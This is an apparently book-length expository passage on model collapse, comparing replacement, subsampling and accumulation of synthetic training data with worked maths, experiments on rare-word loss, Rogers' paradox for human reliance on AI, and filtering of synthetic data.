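Suppose a model has to learn a single number, such as the average wingspan of a species of moth. The first model averages *T* real measurements and gets an answer that is off by a random amount $e_1$. Call the expected square of this error *V*. The model then generates *T* artificial measurements, which scatter around its own answer as widely as the real ones scattered around the truth. Under replacement, the second model averages only those, which adds an independent error $e_2$ of the same typical size. After *n* generations the total error is

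$$e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n$$

The expected squares of independent errors add, so the expected squared error is *nV*, which grows forever.

Under accumulation, the *n*th model averages *n* batches of equal size. The first *n* − 1 batches average out to the previous model's answer, and the new batch averages out to that answer plus $e_n$. Since the new batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, it moves the answer by only $e_n/n$. The expected squared error is therefore

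$$V\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}V\approx 1.64V$$

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved this for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict an outcome from *d* inputs. The multipliers are the same, but *V* is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data.

The table gives the expected squared error in the moth example as a multiple of *V*. It includes a variant of replacement in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the number of measurements grows by *T* every generation. The subsampling figures assume that *T* is large.

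| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing corpus | Subsampling | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 2.90 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 2.93 | 1.64 |

Having more data in later generations doesn't fully explain why accumulation works. Models trained on a synthetic corpus that grows at the same rate have just as much data, yet their error still increases without limit, though very slowly. More data alone would keep the error bounded only if the corpus grew faster, for example by doubling every generation.

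When data accumulate across generations, only 1 per cent of the data are real by generation 100, but the error has barely changed since generation 10. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that a broad class of statistical models can also avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. The proof needs some technical assumptions, and without them collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

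The moth example leaves out narrowing, because every model in it already knows how widely the measurements should scatter. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, analysed bell curves whose mean and variance both have to be learned from the data. Under replacement the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Under accumulation with *n* values per generation, the average variance settles at this fraction of the original:

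$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

That is 98 per cent for 100 values per generation and 84 per cent for ten.

### Experiments with language and image models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 126 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. They trained each generation from scratch. Under replacement, all the models got worse at predicting the original stories over five generations, and by the eighth, one lineage was producing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, later models predicted the stories as well as the first generation did, or better. The later accumulation models also trained for longer, but that doesn't explain the difference, because lineages trained on a growing, all-synthetic corpus still got worse.

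This result is well-known evidence for keeping human data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The result still stands, but a fixed body of text from outside the lineage protected it, regardless of who wrote that text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) makes the same point mathematically: a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from stable sources.

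Accumulation worked less well with images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. Later generators still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Every generation trained on the original photographs, which included those details, so keeping rare examples in the training data does not guarantee that later models will reproduce them.

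Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models for ten generations on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Replacement again caused steady deterioration, and accumulation prevented it. They then tested subsampling in five settings, from bell curves to language models. Under subsampling, error rose more slowly than under replacement and usually levelled off, though at a higher level than under accumulation, as in the moth example.

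They also fine-tuned a Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic data, and found that both the amount of real data and its share mattered. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones improved the model's predictions. Beyond that, synthetic examples almost always made predictions worse, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture with ten times as many real examples. A developer with plenty of human data may therefore gain more from removing synthetic text than from collecting more human text. The experiment covered only one round of fine-tuning on one dataset, so the 1,024 threshold is unlikely to apply elsewhere.

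### Are old data enough?

Researchers studying image generators had already disagreed about whether a lineage needs a continuing supply of new human data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared lineages trained on synthetic images alone, on synthetic images plus a fixed set of real ones, and on synthetic images plus new real ones every generation. They concluded that without enough new real data in each generation, either the quality or the diversity of the images would progressively fall. They called this Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

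Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, reached a different conclusion, that a fixed set of real data can be enough. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. They proved that a lineage which starts close to the best model it could learn will return to it if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac{1}{2}$$

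Here ε is the distance between that best model's output and the real data, and *L* and α describe how the training objective behaves near the best model. If the best model is perfect, ε is zero and the condition requires more than two real examples for every synthetic one. With four real examples for every synthetic one, each round of training cuts a small deviation to at most a third of its size.

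The condition guarantees stability, but a lineage that doesn't meet it may still be stable. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, one generator of small everyday images remained stable with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, but the same kind of generator needed more than two real images for each synthetic one to remain stable when it produced faces. The proof also assumes that each model continues training from its predecessor's weights, whereas frontier developers have generally trained new versions from scratch.

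### Why a little synthetic data might still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*, concluding that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also studied linear regression, but assumed that the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule, and that generating more examples does not make the rule more accurate.

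If a share *p* of the data is synthetic, a model with unlimited data ends up a fraction *p* of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. Its squared error is then $p^2c^2$, where $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. Adding the ordinary error from having only *n* examples in total gives, for large *n*,

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Adding data reduces the first term but not the second. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, σ² and *c*² are both 1, and 1 per cent of the data is synthetic. The second term is then 0.0001. At 100,000 examples the first term is a hundred times larger, so the effect of the synthetic data would go unnoticed. At ten million the two terms are equal, and at a billion the model's error is about a hundred times what it would be with human data alone.

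In the formula, any fixed share of synthetic data sets a floor on the error, and a smaller share sets a lower floor. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the harmful share as 0.1 per cent, but the formula has no threshold at that figure or at 1 per cent. The floor matters most for very large training sets, and how much it matters depends on *c*², which nobody has measured for a frontier model.

Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments only partly support the warning. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving. Synthetic text slowed improvement in small GPT-2 language models trained on children's stories, but the models had not yet reached the plateau the researchers expected.

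They also found a way to avoid the floor. If each generation trains on a mixture with a constant share of human data, and then generates the synthetic part of the next mixture, the learned rule gets closer to the true one as the datasets grow. In the long run the error is 1/(1 − *p*²) times what the same amount of all-human data would give, where *p* is the synthetic share. That is a third more if half the data are synthetic, and about five times as much if 90 per cent are. But the developer has to keep finding human data in proportion to the rest, and be able to tell it from synthetic data.

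### The same lineage can collapse or not

Much of the disagreement comes from the two groups using different baselines. After 100 generations of accumulation, the expected squared error in the moth example is 1.63*V*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would compare this with the first model's error, *V*, and conclude that the lineage has not collapsed. But the lineage now has 100*T* measurements, and if all of them were real, its error would be *V*/100. By the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues, its error is 163 times as high as it should be, and the lineage has stopped benefiting from more data.

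The second comparison matters if the developer could have obtained that much human data. Otherwise, it is fairer to compare training with and without the synthetic data. In the moth example, leaving it out is better, because training every model on the original *T* measurements would keep the error at *V*. But real models can benefit from synthetic data, as Gemma did when it had few real examples. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) likewise finds that synthetic data can help by reducing bias, the systematic part of a model's error.

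Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Three describe error on real data that rises by a large amount, by any amount, or without limit. Four describe output that loses variance, loses rare cases, loses whole categories, or starts to include things that never occurred in the real data. The eighth, which *A Tale of Tails* (2024) helped to establish, is a change in how quickly error falls as the training set grows.

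In one example, an image generator trained on a fixed set of real faces plus synthetic ones. On a standard measure, the distance between its output and real photographs doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) more helpfully calls the disorder "mitigated" in such cases, and "prevented" only when later generations don't get worse at all.

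Results averaged over many lineages can also mislead. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues for asking what will almost certainly happen to a single lineage, since a developer trains only one.

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not grow catastrophically in future frontier models, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. Several of them also ran the accumulation experiments, so they are not neutral judges, but they are clearly right that replacement is unrealistic. Subsampling with a falling human share seems closer to what developers will face, and there is less evidence about it. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare knowledge, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. This could happen even if average error stays limited, because rare cases contribute little to an average.

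### Fresh data as migration

Le directly measured the loss of rare words in lineages that received new human text every generation. In population genetics, migrants can bring back variants that an isolated population has lost by drift, and Le treats the new text as the migrants.

Each generation of the Darwin lineage trained on 30,000 words. If 10 per cent of them are fresh, a word that Darwin used once in 10,000 words has about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in those 3,000 words. If such a word disappears, it returns after about four generations on average, so the lineage's vocabulary settles at a size where losses and returns balance.

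| Training text in each generation | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Rare words kept after 12 generations | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | None | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.3 times |
| Original corpus plus all later synthetic text | None | 1.00 | 1.3 times |

All the fractions are relative to the original corpus. The first 10 per cent of fresh text preserves more words than the next 20 per cent, because additional text keeps repeating the same fairly common words and still lacks the rarest. The *Moby-Dick* lineages kept almost the same fractions.

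Lineages keep many more rare words than the fresh text supplies, because copying preserves some of what arrived earlier. If fresh text alone supplies a fraction φ of the rare words and copying fidelity is σ, the fraction *q* that a lineage holds in the long run satisfies

$$q=\varphi+(1-\varphi)\,\sigma q$$

With 30 per cent fresh text, φ is 0.40 and *q* is 0.75, which implies a copying fidelity of about 0.78. Fresh text supplies 40 of every 100 rare words in each generation, and copying preserves another 35.

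A model that reproduces its training text poorly needs more human text. When 30 per cent of the training text was fresh human text, Le's tiny character-by-character network kept 41 per cent of its rare words, compared with 4 per cent without any. With the same share, OPT-125m, which restarted from its pretrained weights every generation, kept 81 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without any. So no single percentage of human text will protect every lineage.

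A percentage may also be the wrong measure for rare knowledge. Ten per cent of a corpus a thousand times larger would contain about 300 copies of the word in the example, and the lineage would almost certainly keep it, though much rarer words would still be at risk. By contrast, the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found depends on the synthetic share and does not change with the size of the corpus. This may partly explain why both the number and the share of real examples mattered for Gemma.

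### What an archive can and cannot do

Le borrows from population genetics to describe a preserved corpus as a permanent source of migrants. If one generation fails to reproduce a word, the next can still learn it from the corpus. Accumulation gets a perfect score in the table because the score measures which words appear in the training text, and that text always includes the original. The model itself still got somewhat worse at predicting Darwin, with its perplexity growing by a factor of 1.3.

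Subsampling also dilutes the archive. After 100 generations of equal size, only about 1 per cent of a random sample from the pool is original text, so the sample will lack most of the archive's rarest words. A developer can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of every training set for human text, if somebody has kept that text separate.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the leading developers already hold large collections of data from before synthetic text was common. In early 2025 they described the industry as training on more and better-filtered data every year while the human share declines. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions. Developers also produce synthetic text on purpose, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a software framework for doing so, cites a guide to generating trillions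 of tokens. To tell how close a real lineage is to any of the limits above, we would need to know how much of its training text people wrote and how that changed from one version to the next.

Even a perfectly preserved archive does not prevent stagnation. In the moth example, accumulation never brings the error below *V*, because every later measurement derives from the same *T* real ones. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly shows that accumulating synthetic data cannot improve a lineage from one generation to the next. If people instead measured another *T* moths every generation, the error would fall to *V*/10 by the tenth generation and *V*/100 by the hundredth. They would also notice if the moths' wingspans changed, which they could not learn from an archive of old measurements.

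## Knowledge that goes out of date, and who supplies its replacement

A lineage of models can copy its training text perfectly and still get worse, because some of the text stops being true. If a minister resigns, a model that repeats last year's articles will give an outdated answer about who holds the post. Somebody has to find out the new answer and write it down, and people may stop doing that if they can ask a model instead.

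### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) asked whether a species benefits when its members can copy one another. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment that sometimes changes. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves how to behave. This is risky, just as a rat that tries unfamiliar foods occasionally eats poison. Others avoid this risk by copying a random member of the previous generation, but may pick up behaviour that no longer suits the environment.

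When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has just investigated the environment. The copiers get recent information without having to investigate, so they do better than the investigators and multiply. As they multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. Copying stops spreading when copiers do exactly as well as investigators. But investigators do only as well as they always did, so the average snerdwump ends up no better off than before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

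Let *c* be the cost of investigating, as a fraction of the benefit of behaving correctly, and *u* the probability that the environment changes in a generation. If copying is free, the two strategies pay equally when the share of investigators is

$$\frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

With *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05, that is about 12 per cent. If the environment changes twice as often, it is 26 per cent.

Rogers thought human culture had obviously helped people to settle most of the world, so his model must leave something out. Individuals in the model don't copy successful individuals more than others, improve on what they copy, or consider how good the available information is before deciding to copy. Learners in Henrich's model do seek out the most skilled teacher, but their environment doesn't change.

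### Missing answers and stale answers

Le's equation for the rare words that a lineage keeps also covers facts that can change. As before, φ is the share that fresh text supplies and σ is the copying fidelity. If each fact changes with probability *u* in a generation, the share of facts that the lineage has right is

$$q_{t+1}=\varphi+(1-\varphi)\,\sigma(1-u)\,q_t$$

If fresh text doesn't supply the right answer, an earlier right answer has to survive copying and still be true. The share of stale answers is approximately

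$$z_{t+1}=(1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(u\,q_t+z_t)$$

These are answers that have just become false, plus older stale answers that the lineage has copied again.

Suppose that in each generation fresh text supplies 40 per cent of facts and 10 per cent of facts change. With perfect copying, the lineage settles at 87 per cent right answers, 13 per cent stale and none missing. With a copying fidelity of 0.78, it settles at 69 per cent right, 6 per cent stale and 25 per cent missing. Poor copying loses many right answers but also removes some stale ones.

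Old text can go out of date by lacking new words, even if nothing in it has become false. Le trained word-counting models on a window of 3,000 sentences that moved through Darwin's and Melville's books. When the window stood still, training text that was 30 per cent fresh contained 81 per cent as many of the current rare words as an entirely fresh corpus. When the window moved on completely every generation, that figure fell to 70 per cent.

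### 2,000 people who keep moving

To study facts that become false, Le returned to the lineages of small language models that learned where 2,000 invented people lived. This time, each person had a set chance of moving to another of the 50 cities between generations. Fresh text gave everyone's current city, while the previous model's text gave whatever city that model had learned. The 200 best-known people each appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, and the 1,000 most obscure each appeared about once.

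The table shows results with 30 per cent fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. The last column is for a lineage trained entirely on fresh text.

| Chance of moving per generation | Restarted weights: right | Restarted weights: stale | Inherited weights: right | Inherited weights: stale | All fresh text: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
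| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moves, inherited weights help because a model can learn an address in generation 2 and its successors can still know it in generation 9, even if no text mentions that person in between. This is how these lineages beat the one that has only fresh text.

When people do move, their old addresses persist in the same way. Someone who appears about once in each generation's text turns up in the fresh 30 per cent only every three or four generations. Until then, the model keeps the old address and may write it into its successor's training text. Models with inherited weights still gave more right answers than restarted models at every rate of change, but their advantage shrank from 46 percentage points to about 16.

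Some of the stale answers are probably bad guesses. At the highest rate of change, a typical person had moved about three times by then, so a wrong city picked at random would be a former home about 6 per cent of the time. Guessing could explain most of the 8 per cent for restarted weights, but only about a fifth of the 21 per cent for inherited ones.

Le estimated φ and σ from restarted lineages in which nobody moved, then used the equations to predict what would happen when people did. For everyone except the 200 best-known people, the predicted accuracy was off by about two percentage points or less on average. The equations worked badly for the best-known people and for lineages that inherited weights, which carry knowledge that never passes through the text. The equations therefore describe lineages that pass on only text well, at least for simple facts and a very small model.

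### When the readers also write the training data

In these experiments, Le chose how much fresh text each lineage received. Outside the laboratory, the amount depends on people's decisions, so Le also modelled those.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1. People can find it out for themselves at a cost *c*, which leaves them with 1 − *c*. Or they can ask the current model for free and be right with probability *a*, which is worth *a* on average. Those who find out write the truth, and those who ask write what the model told them. The next model trains on all of this text. If a share *f* comes from people who found out, and copying is perfect, the next model's accuracy when people use it is

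$$a_{t+1}=(1-u)\,[f+(1-f)\,a_t]$$

If *a* is greater than 1 − *c*, asking pays better, so fewer people find out for themselves and accuracy falls. If *a* is less than 1 − *c*, some people go back to finding out and accuracy rises. The model therefore settles at

$$a=1-c$$

It ends up exactly as reliable as finding out is costly. Putting this value into the accuracy equation gives the share of fresh text:

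$$f=\frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

This share equals Rogers' share of investigators. With *u* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3, the model is right 70 per cent of the time and about 12 per cent of the text is fresh. If 40 per cent were fresh, the model would be right 88 per cent of the time and many people would stop investigating. If only 5 per cent were fresh, it would be right 49 per cent of the time and some people would start investigating again.

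In Le's simulation, people benefit when the model first appears, because it has learned from a population that mostly investigated for themselves. As more people rely on it, their average payoff falls back to 0.70, the same as without the model. A developer can't prevent this by building a model that learns more efficiently from the same people, because that only lets more of them stop investigating.

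Imperfect copying raises the required share of fresh text from 12 to 29 per cent at a fidelity of 0.9, and the share would be 19 per cent even if facts never changed. It also rises, to 32 per cent, if the model always gives the majority answer in its training text, because texts stating a new fact then have to outnumber those stating the old one. When models publish text directly, more people have to find out facts for themselves, with the proportion rising from 12 to 31 per cent if such text makes up 60 per cent of the total and copying is perfect.

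The claim that nobody benefits depends on research taking everyone the same effort. When Le let that effort vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, with models writing 30 per cent of the text, the average payoff was 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it. People who find research easy kept doing it, and those who find it hard gained by asking the model. Real people differ widely in what they can easily find out, so the strict paradox probably won't hold for them. Even when effort varies, a model's accuracy still depends on how hard it is for some people to do without it.

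### What cheap checking changes

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a solution to Rogers' paradox. Its critical learners copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. This strategy always beats pure copying. It usually beats investigating everything too, but may not if copying is very inaccurate, if the environment changes very quickly, or if copying takes much more effort than investigating.

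Le added people who ask the model, check its answer at a cost $c_v$, and find out for themselves if it is wrong. Their average payoff is

$$1-c_v-(1-a)\,c$$

Setting this equal to *a*, the payoff from asking without checking, gives an accuracy of

$$a=1-\frac{c_v}{1-c}$$

If finding out lowers the payoff by 0.3 and checking lowers it by 0.05, the model settles at 93 per cent accuracy instead of 70, and the average payoff is also 0.93. Nobody investigates from scratch any more. About 68 per cent of the text now has to come from people who checked, but most of them do no more than check. If checking lowers the payoff by more than 0.21, it is no longer worthwhile and the paradox returns.

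This assumes that a check always reveals an error, but real users may accept a wrong answer that looks right. Le has not tested the equilibrium or the benefit of checking with real users or trained models.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, reached a similar result by simulating 1,000 people and an AI system that learned the population's average behaviour. The paradox persisted even when learning from the AI carried no penalty. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better alone reduced reliance on it but didn't improve the population's knowledge. That knowledge did improve when people could see the AI's answer and then investigate for themselves.

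In another version, each use of the AI reduced a person's own ability to investigate by 10 per cent. When people could copy only the AI, this partly undid the benefit of critical learning. When they could also learn from one another, they gradually stopped using the AI and their knowledge recovered.

Retraining more often helps only up to a point. Collins and colleagues found that infrequent updates did harm, especially in a fast-changing world, but that beyond a certain frequency, updating more often made little difference. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that pools people's beliefs. They find that if the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions.

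Perhaps the most questionable assumption in Le's account is that only people find things out. Collins and colleagues also let the AI investigate for itself, as an agent does when it runs code through a compiler. The population's knowledge improved substantially when investigating took few resources and the AI was usually right, but got worse when the AI investigated often and was usually wrong.

### Will people return to learning when models get worse?

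In Le's model, people will supply new knowledge because they have a reason to when the AI gets worse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a situation in which they may not. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how bonds work, from knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how much risk one can afford. People usually learn both at once, and what they learn about bonds eventually helps others. An AI that gives good personal advice removes much of their reason to study, so the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks.

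Studying also becomes less useful as general knowledge shrinks, so the population can get stuck with none. This happens only if people readily cut back their effort and the AI's advice is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest deliberately making the advice less precise, or finding more effective ways to pool what people learn.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the model's main result depends on how readily people cut back, which nobody developing the model measured. It also finds it increasingly hard to assume that AI cannot create general knowledge, and considers deliberately imprecise AI infeasible in most cases. These are strong objections to a forecast of total collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues already concede part of the second in an extension where some general knowledge survives if AI can generate its own data.

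*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) focuses on shared work. Each of two partners can do their half of a task by hand, give it to AI or do nothing, and both benefit equally from the result. The more people use AI, the worse its work becomes.

In one of their examples, each partner gains 2.5 when both work by hand. Using AI saves the user 0.5 in effort, and people adopt it until work done with it is worth 0.5 less to each partner than work done by hand. The user then breaks even, but the partner loses 0.5 with no saving to offset it. Half the population ends up using AI, and the average gain falls to 2.25.

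Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done the task anyway and some still do it by hand. It raises welfare when nobody would otherwise have done the task. They conclude that a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm, but this assumes that everyone finds the work equally hard. If some find it harder than others, a mixture could mean that those who find it hardest have delegated it, at a net gain. The model also assumes that AI gets worse with use, but developers can limit this decline by keeping their old data.

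Reliance on AI can also narrow what people write. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, modelled people who choose between the full range of human knowledge and cheaper AI output that clusters around common views. When AI output was 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. People in the model can still seek out rare knowledge, so the outcome depends on whether they realise it is valuable.

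*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* adds AI to Henrich's equation as a factor that reduces both the typical copying loss α and the variation β. In one example, giving AI the whole task halves both, while using it only for advice cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent. With 4,000 learners, the hard skill in the earlier worked example would improve each generation by 0.87 units of the original β without AI, 0.44 if everyone delegated and 2.03 if everyone only took advice.

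Yet someone who delegates gets closer to the best teacher's skill, on average, than someone who takes advice, so delegation spreads. In the simulations, advice-taking could prevail only if people learned how to use AI mostly from members of their own group, because the group's long-run progress then mattered. These results depend on the assumed effects of AI on α and β, which still need measuring.

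### What people still contribute

Some evidence suggests that people contribute less to shared sources when they can ask a model. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity there has fallen, and the evidence strongly suggests that programmers are asking AI instead. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite Lyu and colleagues' finding that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. New knowledge may have fallen less than activity, since some of the questions people no longer post may already have had answers.

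Machine-written text is entering the sources that future models will learn from. Baumann and colleagues cite studies that found it in Wikipedia, American newspapers and scientific papers. These studies support the assumption that models' output returns to the training data, but they don't measure *f* in Le's equation, because *f* counts only text by people who found something out.

A person can write an article whose substance comes from a model, so counting machine-written text would not show how much of the data is fresh. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. A detector of AI text would classify the article as human-written, and a developer might count it as fresh data, although it only repeats ChatGPT's answer. Writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes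 such articles much cheaper to produce.

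## Choosing which synthetic data to keep

Few developers train on everything a model generates. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often screen synthetic sentences with grammar checkers or a second language model, and synthetic images with a classifier or human reviewers. Filtering web text is also routine. For example, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the FineWeb-Edu corpus, whose makers had a Llama model rate pages for educational value and then trained a classifier on the ratings to choose pages. Users also filter images when they pick which ones to keep working with. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues,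 2024) points out that a public dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge.

Le sorts filters by comparing them with ways of choosing whom to copy. Le likens filters that keep text resembling other text to *conformist* learning, in which learners adopt the most common behaviour at a higher rate than its share of the population. If 60 per cent of villagers plant early, someone who copies a random villager has a 60 per cent chance of planting early. Following the majority of three random villagers raises that chance to 65 per cent.

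Other filters keep whatever users or a scoring model rate highest. This corresponds to *payoff-biased* learning, or copying whoever does best, as Henrich's learners do. Filters that check an output against the world, for instance by running a program to see if it works, are closest to *critical* learning, but most only discard answers that fail, while a critical learner also finds the right one.

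### Keeping what looks typical

A language model can calculate the probability of any text, so it takes little compute to filter samples by keeping those the model scores as most likely. In each of ten generations, Le had OPT-125m write twice as much text as needed and trained the next generation on the likelier half. The training text ended up with 5% of its original rare-word coverage, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The variety of the model's writing also fell, to 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940.

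Sentences with rare words tend to rank low on this criterion. In a ten-word sentence, replacing a word of probability 1 in 20 with one of probability 1 in 10,000 raises the average penalty by about 0.6 nats per word. The next model is therefore trained on fewer rare words, gives them lower probabilities, and ranks sentences that contain them even lower.

Le also tried several filters on the trigram lineages that began with Darwin's book. The table shows the results after twelve generations.

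| Sentences kept | Rare words kept | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| Those the model itself found most likely | 0.24 | 7.9 times |
| Those a model of other human text found most likely | 0.02 | 11.2 times |
| Those that best matched human word sequences | 0.03 | 107.5 times |
| Those richest in rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 times |

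Filtering by the trigram model's own likelihoods made little difference, probably because they don't separate good sentences from bad ones as sharply as a neural network's do. The two filters based on human text did much more damage. Le argues that a filter's effect depends on whether its criterion comes from the world or from resemblance to what the system already has. But one of the two human-text filters used a fifth of Darwin's book that the lineage had never seen, and it still removed nearly every rare word. Outside information doesn't protect rare knowledge if the filter uses it only to find typical sentences.

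Filtering by resemblance can help if the filter looks for signs that a machine wrote the text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to estimate the probability *q* that a text is machine-written. They then sampled training texts from a mixed pool with weights proportional to $(1-q)^b$, where a larger *b* penalises suspected machine text more heavily. Two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, got worse over the generations when trained on the whole pool but not when trained on the weighted sample. The final GPT-2 model's perplexity was 26 per cent lower with the detector in one setting and between 1 and 7 per cent lower in the other eleven.

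Le suggests that the detector counteracts conformity by penalising the features that models overuse. A simpler explanation is that the pool always contained human text and the detector raised its share of the sample. When the pool was half human, training on the weighted sample gave better results than training on the human texts alone, so some of the synthetic text may have helped. However, Drayson and colleagues drew a sample 1.5 times the size of the pool, so the extra training may explain part of that gain. They did not test the detector on a pool without human text, where it could only have picked the least machine-like output.

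### Keeping what people prefer

Choosing the best outputs can raise average quality while reducing variety. Suppose a model writes sonnets, ballads, limericks and riddles in equal numbers, and readers score them 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. To choose each poem for the next training set, a reader compares two random poems and keeps the one with the higher score. The next model reproduces the resulting mixture exactly.

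| Round | Sonnets | Ballads | Limericks | Riddles | Average score | Chance that two poems are of different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.50 | 75% |
| 1 | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% | 3.13 | 67% |
| 2 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 3.62 | 46% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 3.90 | 18% |

The average rises even though no sonnet is better than before. By the third round, only about 1 poem in 65,000 is a riddle. A training set of 10,000 poems will therefore probably contain no riddles, and a model trained from scratch on it could not write one.

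Ferbach and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *r*(*x*) be the score of an output *x*, and suppose that users choose among several candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If they see a large number of candidates and the next model learns their choices perfectly, the probability of *x* changes to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

An output that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 10 per cent more common relative to it in each round, and about 148 times more common after 50 rounds. The average of $e^r$ rises each round by its variance divided by its mean, which is the first term of the Price equation that Henrich used. Improvement therefore stops once all the remaining outputs have the same score.

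In the limit, only the highest-scoring outputs survive, in the same proportions as the first model produced them. If many different outputs tie for the top score, the filter itself removes none of them. A test that gives every correct answer the same score may therefore preserve more variety than a ranking, though drift can still remove some correct answers.

Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects and animals. When they favoured images that a classifier rated as likely aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over. They then favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Including two real images for every filtered one kept the classes roughly balanced, and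 the average score still rose before levelling off.

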